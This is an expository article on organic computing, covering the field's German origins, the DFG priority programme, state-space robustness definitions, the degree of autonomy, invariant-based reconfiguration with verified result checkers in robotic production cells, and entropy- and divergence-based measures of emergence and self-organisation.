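# Organic computing and controlled emergence in self-organizing technical systems

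## What organic computing is and how it began

Organic computing is the engineering of technical systems that adapt and organise themselves to stay robust, under goals that people set. It began in Germany in 2002 and 2003 because nobody could list beforehand all the situations that complex technical systems would meet. A car of that time already carried about a hundred electronic controllers, and engineers were starting to link vehicles, factories and sensors into larger networks. The parts of such systems influence one another, and their surroundings keep changing.

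In conventional design, engineers start from an abstract specification and refine it level by level until they have a model detailed enough to control production. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004) point out in *Organic Computing* that this method requires the developer to have thought of every conceivable state of the system in advance. Von der Malsburg (2008) explains in *The Organic Future of Information Technology* why this fails as systems grow. Any assumption a designer makes about the data or the surroundings may turn out false once the system is running, and the number of combinations of false assumptions rises exponentially with the size of the system. Twenty independent assumptions, each of which may hold or fail, already give about a million cases.

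Organic computing moves some decisions from design time, when engineers specify, build and test a system, to run time, when the system operates. For example, a traffic light could set its green times according to the traffic it detects instead of following a timetable fixed by an engineer. Someone still has to decide which choices the light may make, what goal they should serve and which combinations of signals it must never show. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) note in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* that engineers also have to rethink modelling, verification and testing, because every change during operation has to respect real-time and safety constraints.

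### The basic terms

Self-organisation is a change in a system's structure or order that its own parts produce, without detailed outside direction. Von der Malsburg gives the example of a snow crystal, whose ordered, branching shape grows out of elementary interactions between molecules. Tomforde and colleagues use a narrower definition for engineered systems, in which self-organisation changes the system's structure, meaning its components and the links between them. They call it self-configuration when a system changes only its parameters. A traffic light that lengthens its green phase is self-configuring, while lights that coordinate with one another to select which neighbours to synchronise with are self-organising.

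Emergence is a pattern at the level of the whole that arises from local interactions and is not written into any single part. People walking in both directions through a crowded underpass tend to fall into lanes. Nobody directs them. Each person steps in behind someone going the same way, and everyone gets through faster. A motorway jam forms in much the same way. Each driver brakes a little to keep a safe distance from the car in front, the braking spreads backwards, and traffic stops even though there has been no accident. The mechanism does not determine which patterns are desirable, so people have to judge that they want the lanes and not the jam. Researchers therefore speak of controlled emergence, which means leaving parts free to produce collective patterns while encouraging the wanted ones and preventing or ending the unwanted ones.

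The founders' definition of emergence was looser than these examples suggest. Müller-Schloer and colleagues call a property of a whole system emergent if nobody can calculate it by simply adding up the properties of the parts. Their simplest case is an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor, which has a resonance frequency that neither component has alone. The standard formula for that frequency is f = 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance and C the capacitance, so a property can be emergent in this sense without surprising an engineer. They also list marks of emergence that fit the jam much better than the circuit: usually large numbers of individuals, no central control, and coherent patterns that nobody explicitly programmed. Most of the trouble with control comes from such patterns.

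Self-organisation and self-configuration belong to a family of properties that the literature calls "self-x" or "self-\*". Self-healing means that a system detects, diagnoses and repairs its own failures. Self-protection means that it defends itself against attacks and cascading failures, preferably before they do damage. Self-explanation means that it can give reasons for its decisions when a user wants them. Tomforde and colleagues add that it must also ask for help, which it will often need when several goals compete. They also warn that researchers define these properties in very different ways, if they define them at all.

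Self-explanation is the property that matters most to whoever is responsible for the system, but it was a later addition. The position paper that launched the field promised computers that configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves, but did not mention explanation. Müller-Schloer and colleagues added it in 2004. They argued that a developer responsible for a self-organising system must keep some insight into it and some means of control. They said that an artificial neural network lacks this property.

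### Lifelike, and robust before fast

In organic computing, "organic" means lifelike. The field's founders had ordinary silicon chips in mind, and said so repeatedly because readers kept thinking of computers made from DNA or living cells. They looked to biology because organisms function under widely varied conditions, at every level from molecules to societies. Müller-Schloer and colleagues conclude that there must be general strategies for doing this that are useful, robust and "(hopefully)" fairly simple. Their caution is justified, because living things became robust through a very long process in which most failures died, and the maker of a braking system cannot test that way.

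According to Tomforde and colleagues, an organic system should recover sooner than a conventional one after a disturbance, which is a change inside or outside the system that pushes it away from acceptable performance. They call this robustness. They reject speed as the goal and treat self-organisation only as a means. An organic system need not outperform a conventional one in undisturbed conditions, and a comparison there may show no benefit, or even a loss, because adaptation has drawbacks. The 2004 article names several. A learning system makes mistakes and takes effort to train before it yields anything, and its adaptability gives attackers a new way to influence it.

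This account of the goal is partly a later simplification. Robustness was among the promised benefits from the start, but the early texts put self-organisation at the core of the idea, defining an organic computer as a self-organising system that adapts dynamically to the needs of its environment. In 2017 Tomforde and colleagues still found no clear definition of the field in the literature and proposed their own, which starts from a system with sensors and actuators that adapts to its surroundings and keeps improving its own usefulness. They also insist that neither full nor zero autonomy is desirable. The system should make local decisions itself, but its human users should always be able to overrule it.

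### Two origins of one name

Two groups came up with the name "organic computing" separately. Von der Malsburg, who studies how brains organise themselves, used it in a 1999 memorandum and held a meeting on the subject in 2001. He used the term to mean combining neuroscience, molecular biology and software engineering to find new kinds of computer.

In *Some Ideas about Organic Computing*, a contribution to a symposium in Paderborn that November, Wiskott (2001) imagined a machine far from ordinary engineering. His "colump", or computational lump, was a mass of molecular computing elements that nobody had laid out in detail, and perhaps one per cent of it did useful work. Its owner could not load a program into it or back it up, but would have to configure it roughly, let it organise itself and then teach it. Wiskott thought that people would not understand such complex machines in detail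 and could assess their reliability only statistically, through test runs. He would still let one fly a jumbo jet if it were on average more reliable than a human or a conventional computer, and he thought that a conventional program could at least monitor it. He called all this naive speculation, but his last suggestion, that an ordinary program could watch an adaptive system nobody fully understands, is close to the arrangement that engineers soon adopted.

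The engineers' work began separately in November 2002, when the computer-architecture group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computer science society, held a workshop to predict the important technical developments of the next five to ten years. The results appeared in 2003 as *Organic Computing*, a position paper of the GI and the Informationstechnische Gesellschaft (ITG), its counterpart in the electrical engineers' association VDE. *Organic Computing* lists 23 names from universities and companies such as Siemens, and predicts what computers would be like in 2010. In its "smart factory", autonomous robots form temporary teams over a wireless network, notice when one of them fails or has too much to do, and redistribute the work. The paper also predicts a breakthrough in household robots within a few years. According to the GI's chronology, the founders announced the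 initiative at a press conference in Munich and then held two "philosophy workshops" at the monastery of Irsee, where they first discussed what words such as emergence should mean and then chose the flagship projects.

The two lines came together in the 2004 article, which von der Malsburg wrote with the computer engineer Christian Müller-Schloer and Rolf Würtz. They did not agree on everything. In his 2008 chapter, von der Malsburg proposes that people set the goals and leave the rest to the machine. He tells programmers to give up detailed communication with it and "accept loss of insight", whereas in the joint article the responsible developer keeps that insight.

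In the same article, Müller-Schloer and colleagues described the central difficulty as a fundamental contradiction between top-down control and bottom-up creative behaviour, and wrote that it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two. Engineers want the system to do things they did not think of, but only within limits. In the article's traffic example, a learning controller may try out the idea of turning all four lights at a crossing green, but nothing must ever put that idea into practice. Müller-Schloer was more confident in a conference paper of the same year on the feasibility of controlled emergence. He called the contradiction only apparent and proposed to overcome it with an observer/controller architecture, a supervising layer that watches the working system and intervenes where necessary. The joint article dismisses as unrealistic the idea that the hundred controllers of a car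 will spontaneously organise themselves in a sensible way, and recommends opening up existing systems step by step, with higher-level components in control.

### The priority programme, 2005 to 2011

The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of basic research, funded tests of these ideas through its priority programme 1183. The programme ran from 2005 to 2011, with Hartmut Schmeck of Karlsruhe as spokesperson. According to DFG's record, *SPP 1183*, its mission was to "tame complexity in technical systems" by giving them suitable degrees of freedom. The record lists twenty research projects and one coordination project. The research covered traffic control, walking robots, computer chips, camera sensors and radio networks, among other things. Some projects aimed to find ways to steer systems towards desired emergent behaviour and to detect and prevent undesired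 emergent behaviour, while others aimed to build the underlying technology.

Tomforde and colleagues describe the plan as three phases of two years each:

- The first phase was for understanding self-organisation. It was to produce a common terminology, ways of measuring the main properties of organic systems, and a basic concept of how to design and run them.
- In the second phase the projects were to develop the technology that gives systems their self-\* properties, and to collect whatever software proved general enough in an "organic computing toolbox".
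- The third phase was meant to carry the results into technical applications.

The research did not follow this initial plan so neatly. The chronology of the Gesellschaft für Informatik describes the third phase in the same words as the second, as the design and experimental study of general architectures and tools, though this may be a copying error. The heading for one group of projects did change, from "emergent behavior in technical systems" in the first two phases to "controlled self-organization in technical systems" in the third. As for applications, Würtz, Bellman and colleagues (2010) noted in their editorial for a *Special Issue on Organic Computing* that all three papers in the issue stopped at computer simulations, though practical use had partly followed since the papers were submitted.

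### Free processes and guaranteed results

While the programme ran, its members met researchers from other countries three times at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long seminars in computer science. The first seminar, in January 2006, was subtitled "Controlled Emergence". Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2006) describes the problem the organisers set: emergent processes, left to run freely, produce new and unexpected results, while engineers have to guarantee the behaviour they want and avoid side effects. The participants spent much of the week discussing what terms meant. They reached no concise final definition of emergence or self-organisation, but they agreed to drop unscientific notions of emergence and concentrate on what they could measure.

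The organisers also gave a reason why engineers could not avoid the problem by supervising more closely. Bellman, Hofmann and colleagues (2006) wrote in *06031 Executive Summary* that systems with huge numbers of processors and sensors are too large for people to monitor and control entirely from outside, so the systems "will need to help us monitor, control and adapt themselves". Supervisors then rely partly on information from the systems they supervise, a difficulty the summary does not discuss.

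Thirty-two people attended the second seminar, in spring 2008. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2008) gives its guiding question as "How can we build useful self-organizing systems?" The talks, summarised in *08141 Abstracts Collection* (Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues, 2008), varied in focus. Peter Dittrich, who worked on computing modelled on chemistry, asked where the controller is in a system with no identifiable controlling part, and how people are supposed to tell such a system what they want. Peter Lindsay described an attempt to adapt the flocking rules of birds to air traffic, so that each aircraft could improve its own route while the group stayed safely separated.

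Uwe Brinkschulte's talk offered some evidence that the two can go together. His group had built an "artificial hormone system", in which processors settle among themselves who does which task, with no central allocator that could fail. Although the system is self-organising, the group could guarantee in advance tight upper bounds on the time it needs to configure itself and to heal itself after a failure. These bounds don't show whether the resulting allocation is a good one, and they apply to one mechanism with fairly simple rules.

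By the third seminar, in May 2011, the programme was close to its end. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2011) credits the community with an at least partly shared terminology, numerical measures of emergence and self-organisation, and observer/controller structures in applications from traffic control to wireless sensor networks. The organisers then extended the original idea of moving decisions from design time to run time. If this continued, design itself would become a continuing negotiation between constraints from above and opportunities from below, and controlled self-organisation would eventually replace it completely. A higher-level entity, "finally the user", would still have to guide what the components decide. The organisers asked the participants whether this was "a realistic or even desirable vision". They also asked them to agree on concrete demonstrators, or even a single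 common one, to work on afterwards.

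## Specifying acceptable behaviour and measuring robustness

The designer of a self-organising system has to specify what must hold while it runs, without prescribing how the parts achieve it. Designers do this by writing conditions that any state, foreseen or not, either meets or fails, because listing every acceptable state would again require them to foresee everything.

*Formal modeling and verification of systems with self-x properties* (Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif, 2006) describes a production cell with three robots, each of which can drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Every workpiece needs all three operations in that order, and autonomous carts carry the workpieces between robots. Changing tools takes time, so each robot normally does only one task. If the drilling robot's drill breaks, it can swap tasks with another robot, but the carts must then change their routes to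 keep the operations in order. The designer can make this sequence a condition of acceptable behaviour and leave open which robot does each task.

### Target, acceptable, survivable and lost states

Hartmut Schmeck divided the possible states of a system into regions in a talk based on joint work with Christian Müller-Schloer. Schmeck and Müller-Schloer (2008), in *Organic Computing – Controlled Self-organisation*, start from a user who supplies criteria for evaluating a state and thresholds for what is still tolerable. This gives four regions:

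- The target space contains the states that meet the criteria completely.
- The acceptance space also includes states that miss the target but stay within the user's thresholds.
- The survival space also includes unacceptable states from which control actions can bring the system back to an acceptable one.
- Everything else is a "dead zone" of defects that no control action can repair.

The acceptance space matters more in daily operation than the target. Tomforde and colleagues prefer the term "self-improving" to "self-optimising" because a system that must act in real time with limited knowledge often has to settle for a good-enough solution.

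Suppose the cell should finish 60 workpieces an hour and its owner tolerates as few as 45. A cart slows down and output drops to 50. The cell has left the target space, but it is still acceptable and nobody needs to act. Then the drilling robot's drill breaks and output falls to zero. That is unacceptable but survivable, because the other robots have drills and output returns to 50 after the robots swap tasks. If the other two drills also break, the robots can't drill holes however they divide the tasks, and the cell is in the dead zone. A technician with a new drill could still rescue it, so where the dead zone begins depends on which control actions the designer counts.

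The talk uses these regions to define several properties, always relative to a given set of disturbances. A system is weakly robust if every disturbance in the set leaves an acceptable state acceptable, and strongly robust if target states also remain target states. It is adaptable if a disturbance may push it out of the acceptance space but never out of the survival space, and outside control can bring it back. It is adaptive if it returns without outside control. The talk reserves "flexibility" for coping with a change in objectives, such as a new product.

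By these definitions, the cell is adaptive to a broken drill but not robust, because production stops for a while. Tomforde and colleagues count a quick recovery as robustness, so they would call the same cell robust. A claim of robustness therefore needs both a definition and a list of disturbances, since a cell that copes with any single broken tool may be unable to handle a power cut.

### The degree of autonomy

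An adaptive system recovers without outside control, but its users still need some control over it. Schmeck and Müller-Schloer measure how much they have by counting options. Vi is the logarithm of the number of configurations that the working system can take. Ve is the logarithm of the number of settings that people can choose from outside, once a supervising layer sits between them and the working system. With logarithms to base 2, both are in bits. The degree of autonomy is

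α = (Vi − Ve) / Vi.

Suppose a larger production cell has 1,024 possible configurations, or 10 bits, and its operator can only choose one of four production goals, or 2 bits. Then α = (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If the operator also gets an override that can set any of the 1,024 configurations directly, there are 4 × 1,024 outside options, or 12 bits, and α drops to −0.2. α = 1 means that people have no outside control.

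This static value depends only on what people could do. A dynamic version, β, uses what they actually do over a period. It subtracts the bits of external control action from the bits of internal control action, then divides the result by the internal bits. If the supervising layer reconfigures the cell 50 times in a shift, at 10 bits each, and the operator changes the goal five times, at 2 bits each, then β = (500 − 10)/500 = 0.98. The cell with the override then has a static value of −0.2 and a dynamic value of 0.98. The talk's definition of controlled self-organisation requires a low static and a high dynamic degree, which means that people can intervene in many ways but rarely have to. *Adaptivity and Self-organisation in Organic Computing Systems* (Schmeck et al., 2010) bases its account of controlled self-organisation on the degree of autonomy.

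The measure reflects the number of options but not their consequences. Adding an emergency stop as a fifth choice alongside the four goals lowers α only from 0.80 to about 0.77, though the stop may be the operator's most important control. A high β is also ambiguous, since operators may rarely intervene because they have no reason to or because they overlook faults.

### Writing the corridor as an invariant

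The regions and the degree of autonomy help a designer think about control, but a running system also needs a way to determine when to repair itself. The Augsburg group's restore-invariant approach provides one. *A specification and construction paradigm for organic computing systems* (Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues, 2008) divides all states into those in which the system can do its job and those in which it must reconfigure. A logical formula called the invariant is true in every state of the first set, called the corridor, and false in every state of the second. *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles* (Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues) treats emergent behaviour inside the corridor as acceptable and even desirable, and any departure from the corridor as an exception.

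In the production cell, the invariant is about roles. A role specifies where a robot or cart gets a workpiece and in what condition, which tools it applies, and where the workpiece goes next. The invariant joins several conditions with "and", among them these:

- Every tool that a robot's role requires is available at that robot. In symbols, for every robot a and every role r of a, tools(r) ⊆ available(a).
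- If one machine's role is to pass workpieces to a second machine, the second has a role that accepts workpieces from the first.
- The operations already done on a workpiece are the opening steps of its work plan, in the right order.

Sensors keep the list of available tools up to date, and the observer checks the invariant against it. Güdemann and colleagues give the example of a robot that has all three tools and the task of inserting screws. When its drill breaks, the first condition still holds because the robot isn't using the drill, so the controller doesn't act. If the inserting tool then breaks as well, the robot lacks a tool that its role requires. The invariant becomes false, and the controller starts to look for new roles. One solution is for the inserting and tightening robots to swap tasks while the carts change their routes. The same mechanism handles a change of product. If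 the user replaces the work plan with "drill three holes", the controller has to find roles that fit it.

Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), in *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour*, express the duty to repair in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ)).

The box means "always" and the diamond means "now or at some later time", so whenever the invariant INV is false, it must eventually become true again unless Θ holds. Θ allows for a system that has run out of spare parts, and its definition determines how strong the guarantee is. If the designer sets Θ to "false", repair must always succeed, which is impossible to guarantee for a real machine. If Θ means only that the algorithm found no solution, even a poor algorithm satisfies the formula. Designers usually choose a condition between these extremes,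 based on whether enough redundancy remains or the system can still reach a working state.

### Free search and a strict checker

Once the invariant is written as a formula, repair becomes a constraint satisfaction problem. Some variables are fixed, such as which tools still work, and the controller must find values for the roles that make the formula true. Any search method can be used. The Augsburg group used an off-the-shelf constraint solver and also a genetic algorithm, which breeds better solutions from a population of random ones.

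Neither method is a good candidate for a proof of correctness. Fischer, Nafz and colleagues note in *Ensuring correct self-reconfiguration in safety-critical applications by verified result checking* (2011) that proving the solver correct would mean verifying about 40,000 lines of code, while the genetic algorithm cannot be proved correct because it can in principle return invalid results. They instead use a small separate program, the result checker, which tests each proposed set of roles against the invariant and passes it to the robots only if every condition holds.

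This works because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Finding a factor of a large number is hard, but a single division shows whether a proposed factor is right. No known method solves all constraint problems quickly, but a program can check a proposed solution in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The checker for the tool condition goes through every robot, role and required tool, and looks each tool up in the robot's list.

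Fischer and colleagues proved with the theorem prover KIV that this procedure always finishes, and that it answers "correct" exactly when the condition is true. The proof needed five intermediate results of about 25 steps each, and 77 per cent of it was automatic. When the checker rejects a proposal, the controller can rerun a random search, stop a deterministic solver from returning the same answer, or try another method. Engineers can replace the search method without changing the proof.

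The search doesn't need a central controller either. Nafz and colleagues describe a chain of agents in which agent 3 loses a capability it needs. It forms a coalition and asks its neighbours to join, one after the other. Agent 2 can't help, but agent 4 has the missing capability, so agents 3 and 4 exchange tasks. Agent 5 joins because it will now receive its workpieces from a different neighbour. The rest of the system can keep working until the repair is finished and the coalition dissolves. Nafz and colleagues can prove that such a local repair restores the invariant for the whole system, provided nothing outside the coalition fails in the meantime. The repair takes longer if the nearest agent with the missing capability is far away.

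### Where the guarantee ends

Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif modelled the first version of the cell in SMV, a program that examines every possible course of events in a finite model. They left out the repair algorithm and assumed that it would produce a correct configuration whenever one existed. Under that assumption, they showed that every workpiece eventually receives all three operations as long as a correct configuration is possible, and that no workpiece ever receives them in the wrong order.

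The guarantee holds only "as long as a correct configuration is possible", so its scope depends on how "possible" is defined. In the 2006 model, each robot takes exactly one task. At least three tools must therefore be out of action at once to rule out every assignment, either the same tool on all three robots or all the tools on one robot. In the second case, the two intact robots could still make the product by changing tools, only more slowly. The model's definition of a correct configuration excludes this, so the guarantee no longer applies even though the cell could still work. Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif point out that a designer may define possibility more broadly.

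The placement of spare capacity also matters. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a cell in which only one robot has a particular tool, and that robot carries three copies of it. The cell keeps working if two of the copies break, but it stops if the robot breaks down. The group developed a method for finding the smallest combinations of failures that stop the whole cell, which engineers can use to decide where to put spares before they build anything.

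The specification is weaker on timing, because "eventually" sets no deadline and a cell that takes a week to recover still satisfies the formula. For three robots, five carts and two stores, the constraint solver took a couple of seconds. But the number of possible solutions can grow exponentially with the number of agents and capabilities, and Güdemann and colleagues concluded that such a solver suits only systems with few components. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that their design, which puts self-organisation in the upper software layers, rules out any reconfiguration with a hard real-time limit, so it could not rebalance a vehicle during a skid.

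The checker can stop a bad configuration but can't ensure that the search finds a good one. Its proof covers a formal description of the checking procedure, which Fischer and colleagues then systematically translated into the Java program that runs. The checker also relies on the system's recorded state, so if a sensor fails to report a broken drill, the checker will approve a role that uses the drill.

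The most serious problem is that every role can satisfy the invariant while the carts still crash. A proof confirmed that two carts in the 2006 model could never be in the same place during production. When the group simulated the cell two years later, they found that a new assignment of roles might make carts collide on their way between robots, because the role assignment ignored the floor layout. Güdemann and colleagues had looked for counterexamples to their invariants and found none, but they had no proof that the invariants were right. They wrote that it is generally hard to decide whether a set of invariants correctly separates working states from faulty ones.

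The approach therefore suits systems like the cell, which have discrete tasks, a known work plan and a few seconds to spare. Instead of having to prove a complicated search program correct, people can read and argue about a short list of conditions, though they still have to think of everything the list should cover, such as the carts.

### Scoring a loss and a recovery

An invariant gives a yes or a no at each moment. To compare two systems, an engineer also needs to know how much a disturbance costs. The usual ingredients are a utility, meaning a number U(t) for how well the system is doing at time t, and the level U₀ that it would have had without the disturbance. The total loss is the area between the two curves,

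L = ∫ (U₀ − U(t)) dt,

taken from the start of the disturbance until the system has recovered. The area grows with the depth of the fall and with its duration.

If the cell that finishes 60 workpieces an hour stops completely for one hour, it loses 60 workpieces. It also loses 60 if it slows to 50 an hour for six hours. The scores are equal, but with a tolerated minimum of 45 an hour, only the stopped cell leaves the acceptance space. The difference may not matter in a factory with a full warehouse, but it certainly would for a hospital's power supply. The result should therefore include the depth and duration of the drop as well as the area.

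Expressing the loss as a percentage can also mislead, because the result depends on the observation period. Sixty lost workpieces are 17 per cent of normal output over six hours but only 4 per cent over a day, so a longer period makes any system look more robust. Comparing each cell with its own normal output also favours slow cells. A cell that normally finishes only 40 workpieces an hour loses 40 when it stops for an hour, and so appears to cope better than a faster cell. Measuring both against the same required output removes this advantage, because the slow cell then accumulates a loss even without a disturbance.

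A wrong choice of utility does the most damage to a robustness measurement. If the utility is whether the invariant holds, and the invariant allows one robot to do several tasks, a cell that still runs with only one robot scores as fully recovered, even though Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif expect its output to fall considerably. For this reason, Fischer and colleagues use a checker to decide whether a configuration is valid and a separate fitness function to rate properties such as throughput.

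Counting output can overstate robustness. Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif mention that a cell that can no longer tighten screws might go on drilling holes and inserting screws to keep at least part of its function. A utility function that counts workpieces leaving the cell would show no loss, and one that counts tool operations would show a loss of a third, even if customers rejected every product.

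## Measuring emergence with entropy and its successors

A utility function may react only after a harmful pattern has formed. For example, by the time throughput on a motorway falls, there is already a jam. Engineers who want to control emergence therefore also need a measure that changes while a pattern is forming. In *Quantitative Emergence*, Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006) point out that people can judge intuitively whether emergence is occurring in a system they are watching, but that self-organising machines need an automatic way to recognise it. They define emergence as the formation of order from disorder based on self-organisation, and measure that order with entropy.

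### Order as missing entropy

In information theory, entropy measures how evenly a set of observations fills the available possibilities. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, sets out the calculation in four steps:

1. Choose an attribute that all the parts have, such as colour, position or direction, and divide its possible values into bins.
2. Observe every part and assign it to a bin.
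3. Divide the number of parts in each bin j by the total number of parts. The result, pⱼ, serves as an estimate of the probability of that bin.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, adding up over all the bins. An empty bin contributes zero.

H is in bits. It is zero when all the parts share one bin, and it reaches its maximum, Hmax, when every bin holds the same number of parts. With n bins, Hmax is log₂ n. Emergence is the shortfall from this maximum:

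E = Hmax − H, and as a relative value e = (Hmax − H) / Hmax.

The relative value always lies between 0 and 1.

Richter's example has nine balls, each either red or green. There are two bins, so Hmax is 1 bit. With five green balls and four red ones,

H = −(5/9) log₂(5/9) − (4/9) log₂(4/9) = 0.471 + 0.520 = 0.991,

and E is 0.009. With eight balls of one colour and one of the other, H is 0.151 + 0.352 = 0.503, and E rises to 0.497. Because Hmax is 1, e has the same values as E.

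An observer can repeat this for several attributes and pass the list of results to the controller as a fingerprint. Richter illustrates a fingerprint with six attributes: two coordinates, colour, state, direction and intention. He wants such a measure to be independent of the number of parts, have a fixed range, be available while the system runs, and rank situations correctly. He needs the values only for ranking, so 0.4 means more emergence than 0.2, but not twice as much.

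Richter also says that a value of 0 would correspond to perfect behaviour. That suits his simulation, where the pattern is a harmful crowd, but it would be the wrong way round for an underpass, where the pattern is useful lanes.

### Order that nobody imposed

If someone repaints three of the four red balls green, H falls from 0.991 to 0.503. It falls just as far if the balls change colour in response to their neighbours, but only this second case is emergence. Richter calls order a necessary but not a sufficient condition for emergence, because the pattern must also develop without outside intervention. Engineers therefore need separate evidence of the cause, such as a record of outside commands.

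A drop in entropy with no commands on record doesn't prove emergence either. Suppose a hundred robots each have a heat sensor and a rule to move into the shade. They all end up in the same corner, and the entropy of their positions drops sharply, even though they never interacted and each would have gone there alone.

Richter defines emergence as the fall in entropy between the start and end of a self-organising process, but the formula uses the maximum entropy, Hmax, instead of the starting entropy. Robots that a technician has parked in a row therefore score high before they have done anything. Engineers can avoid this mistake by also recording the starting entropy.

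### How the value can mislead

The result depends on which attribute is measured. Richter shows nine balls of mixed colours in a neat formation, orderly by position but disorderly by colour. He also borrows an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. Ice cream taken out of the freezer loses its structure, but it also comes into equilibrium with the room, which an observer could count as a gain in order.

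Sometimes no single attribute reveals the pattern. Suppose 20 people walk through the underpass, and at first each half of it holds five people going each way. Then they form two lanes, with ten people walking north on the left and ten walking south on the right. The attributes "direction" and "side" each have ten people in each bin before and after, so E is zero both times. The lanes show up only if the engineer combines the two attributes into four bins, such as "north and left". H then falls from 2 bits to 1, and e rises from 0 to 0.5. But combining attributes soon produces more bins than anyone can fill with data. For example, six attributes with ten bins each give a million combined bins.

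The value of e also depends on bin size. If eight robots stand in a corridor eight metres long, two in each of the first four metres, then e is 1 with four-metre bins, because all the robots share one bin. The same positions give 0.5 with two-metre bins and 0.33 with one-metre bins.

Finally, very different arrangements can have the same emergence value. Richter places five agents in a plus sign on a three-by-three grid, so the columns hold one, three and one agents, and so do the rows. For each coordinate, H is 1.371 and Hmax is log₂ 3 = 1.585, so e is 0.135. (Richter prints 0.136 because he rounds H to 1.37 first.) If the agents form an L along two walls instead, one column and one row still hold three agents and the others hold one each, so both values of e stay the same. Using the nine squares as bins is worse, because if no two agents can share a square, every arrangement has the same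 entropy, log₂ 5.

This happens because the formula uses only how full the bins are, not which bins are neighbours. Richter's simulation has 40 chickens on a grid 30 squares wide. If they formed two groups at opposite walls, with 20 in each of the two outermost columns, e for the horizontal position would be about 0.80. It would be the same if they formed a single crowd, with 20 in each of the two middle columns.

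Richter accepts that in theory the measure cannot separate critical from harmless situations. He argues that it works in his simulation because a wounded chicken always attracts the others, so the misleading scattered arrangements don't occur. That defence is fair for agents whose behaviour he programmed himself, but much weaker for systems whose observer is supposed to detect patterns nobody expected.

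He also tried a simpler measure, which divides the grid into nine large squares and gives the density of chickens in the fullest one. This shows where the crowd is, and Richter considers its results unique. But the measure also depends on where the borders between squares fall, since 40 chickens gathered around a point where four squares meet would count as four groups of ten.

### Comparing two distributions

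Fisch, Jänicke and colleagues (2010), in a refinement also entitled *Quantitative Emergence*, base the measure on divergence, a number for how far one probability distribution lies from another. It can handle continuous attributes such as speed as well as separate categories. The best-known divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where p and q are the two distributions. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

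The older measure is a special case of the divergence. If q gives every bin the same probability 1/n, the formula reduces to log₂ n − H, which is E. Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure therefore always compares the system with complete disorder. With a divergence, engineers can choose another reference, such as the system's normal operation.

The choice of reference can change the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the agents are in the left half of a hall and 20 per cent in the right half, and later the proportions are reversed. H is 0.722 both times, so E doesn't change, but the divergence between the two distributions is 0.8 log₂ 4 + 0.2 log₂ ¼ = 1.2 bits.

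For a continuous attribute, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum. This removes a basic defect of binning, because the entropy of a continuous quantity grows without limit as the bins get narrower, while the divergence between two smooth densities normally converges to a fixed value. Some of the arbitrariness of binning remains, because the engineer still has to estimate the densities from a limited number of observations and choose how much to smooth them.

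### Measuring self-organisation from messages

All these calculations need access to the attributes of the parts. If the parts belong to different owners, an engineer may be able to observe only the messages between them. Tomforde, Kantert and Sick (2017) propose a measure for this situation in *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*. They assume that parts have to communicate to change their relationships, so a change in the system's structure should also change the pattern of messages. Each message is one observation, consisting of a sender, a receiver, a size and a time, and the measure doesn't require knowing what the message means. It excludes messages to or from anyone outside the system, including users and central controllers.

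The engineer estimates the distribution p of messages in an earlier period and the distribution q in the current period, which must be equally long. The degree of self-organisation is the average of the two divergences:

KL₂(p, q) = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)].

The average is needed because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ. This definition is the better starting point for an implementation, because the expanded version in the paper has a sign error and does not give zero for identical distributions.

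An earlier method from the same group used graphs showing which agents had communicated or reached agreements. It counted the links that differed between two graphs and divided by the number of agents. The engineer had to know which messages concerned the organisation of the system, and the relationships had to be stable and between pairs of agents. The newer method drops these requirements.

The earlier period can be the one just before the current one, or a fixed period such as the start of operation. Suppose traffic lights form "green waves" towards the city centre in the morning and away from it in the afternoon. One of them sends 80 per cent of its messages to its western neighbour and 20 per cent to its eastern neighbour, and these shares are reversed at midday. A comparison with the previous period gives 1.2 bits once, then zero. A comparison with the morning gives 1.2 bits all afternoon.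 Tomforde and colleagues expect a fixed reference to be better at detecting slow changes but worse for oscillations, and suggest using both kinds of reference. They discuss the green waves only as a thought experiment, without simulation results.

They also list some limits of the measure. If all the parts meet at regular intervals and broadcast to one another, the distribution of messages hardly changes, even though the system may reorganise itself every time. The measure also has no upper bound, and it becomes infinite if one type of message disappears altogether, unless the engineer smooths the estimates.

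A more serious difficulty is that message patterns also change for other reasons. A faulty device may flood the network, or a software update may alter the size of every message, and both would register as self-organisation. A high value is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the parts have formed a new structure, let alone a better one.

### The same words with opposite meanings

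Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, also start from Shannon's entropy but call nearly the opposite quantity emergence. They regard emergence as new information that a process produces, so they divide the information coming out of the process by the information going in:

E = I_out / I_in.

Self-organisation is the reduction in information, S = I_in − I_out. For a random input, with I_in normalised to 1, emergence is E = I_out and self-organisation is S = 1 − I_out. Complexity is C = 4 × E × S, which is highest when order and variety are balanced.

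If the nine balls are the output of such a process, the five-and-four mixture has an emergence of 0.991 and a self-organisation of 0.009 by this definition. Mnif and Müller-Schloer would give it an emergence of 0.009. For eight balls and one, Gershenson and Fernández's emergence drops to 0.503, while Mnif and Müller-Schloer's rises to 0.497. The complexity rises from about 0.04 to almost exactly 1. Both definitions use the same entropy calculation, but an engineer who compares published "emergence" values without checking the formula could rank two systems the wrong way round.

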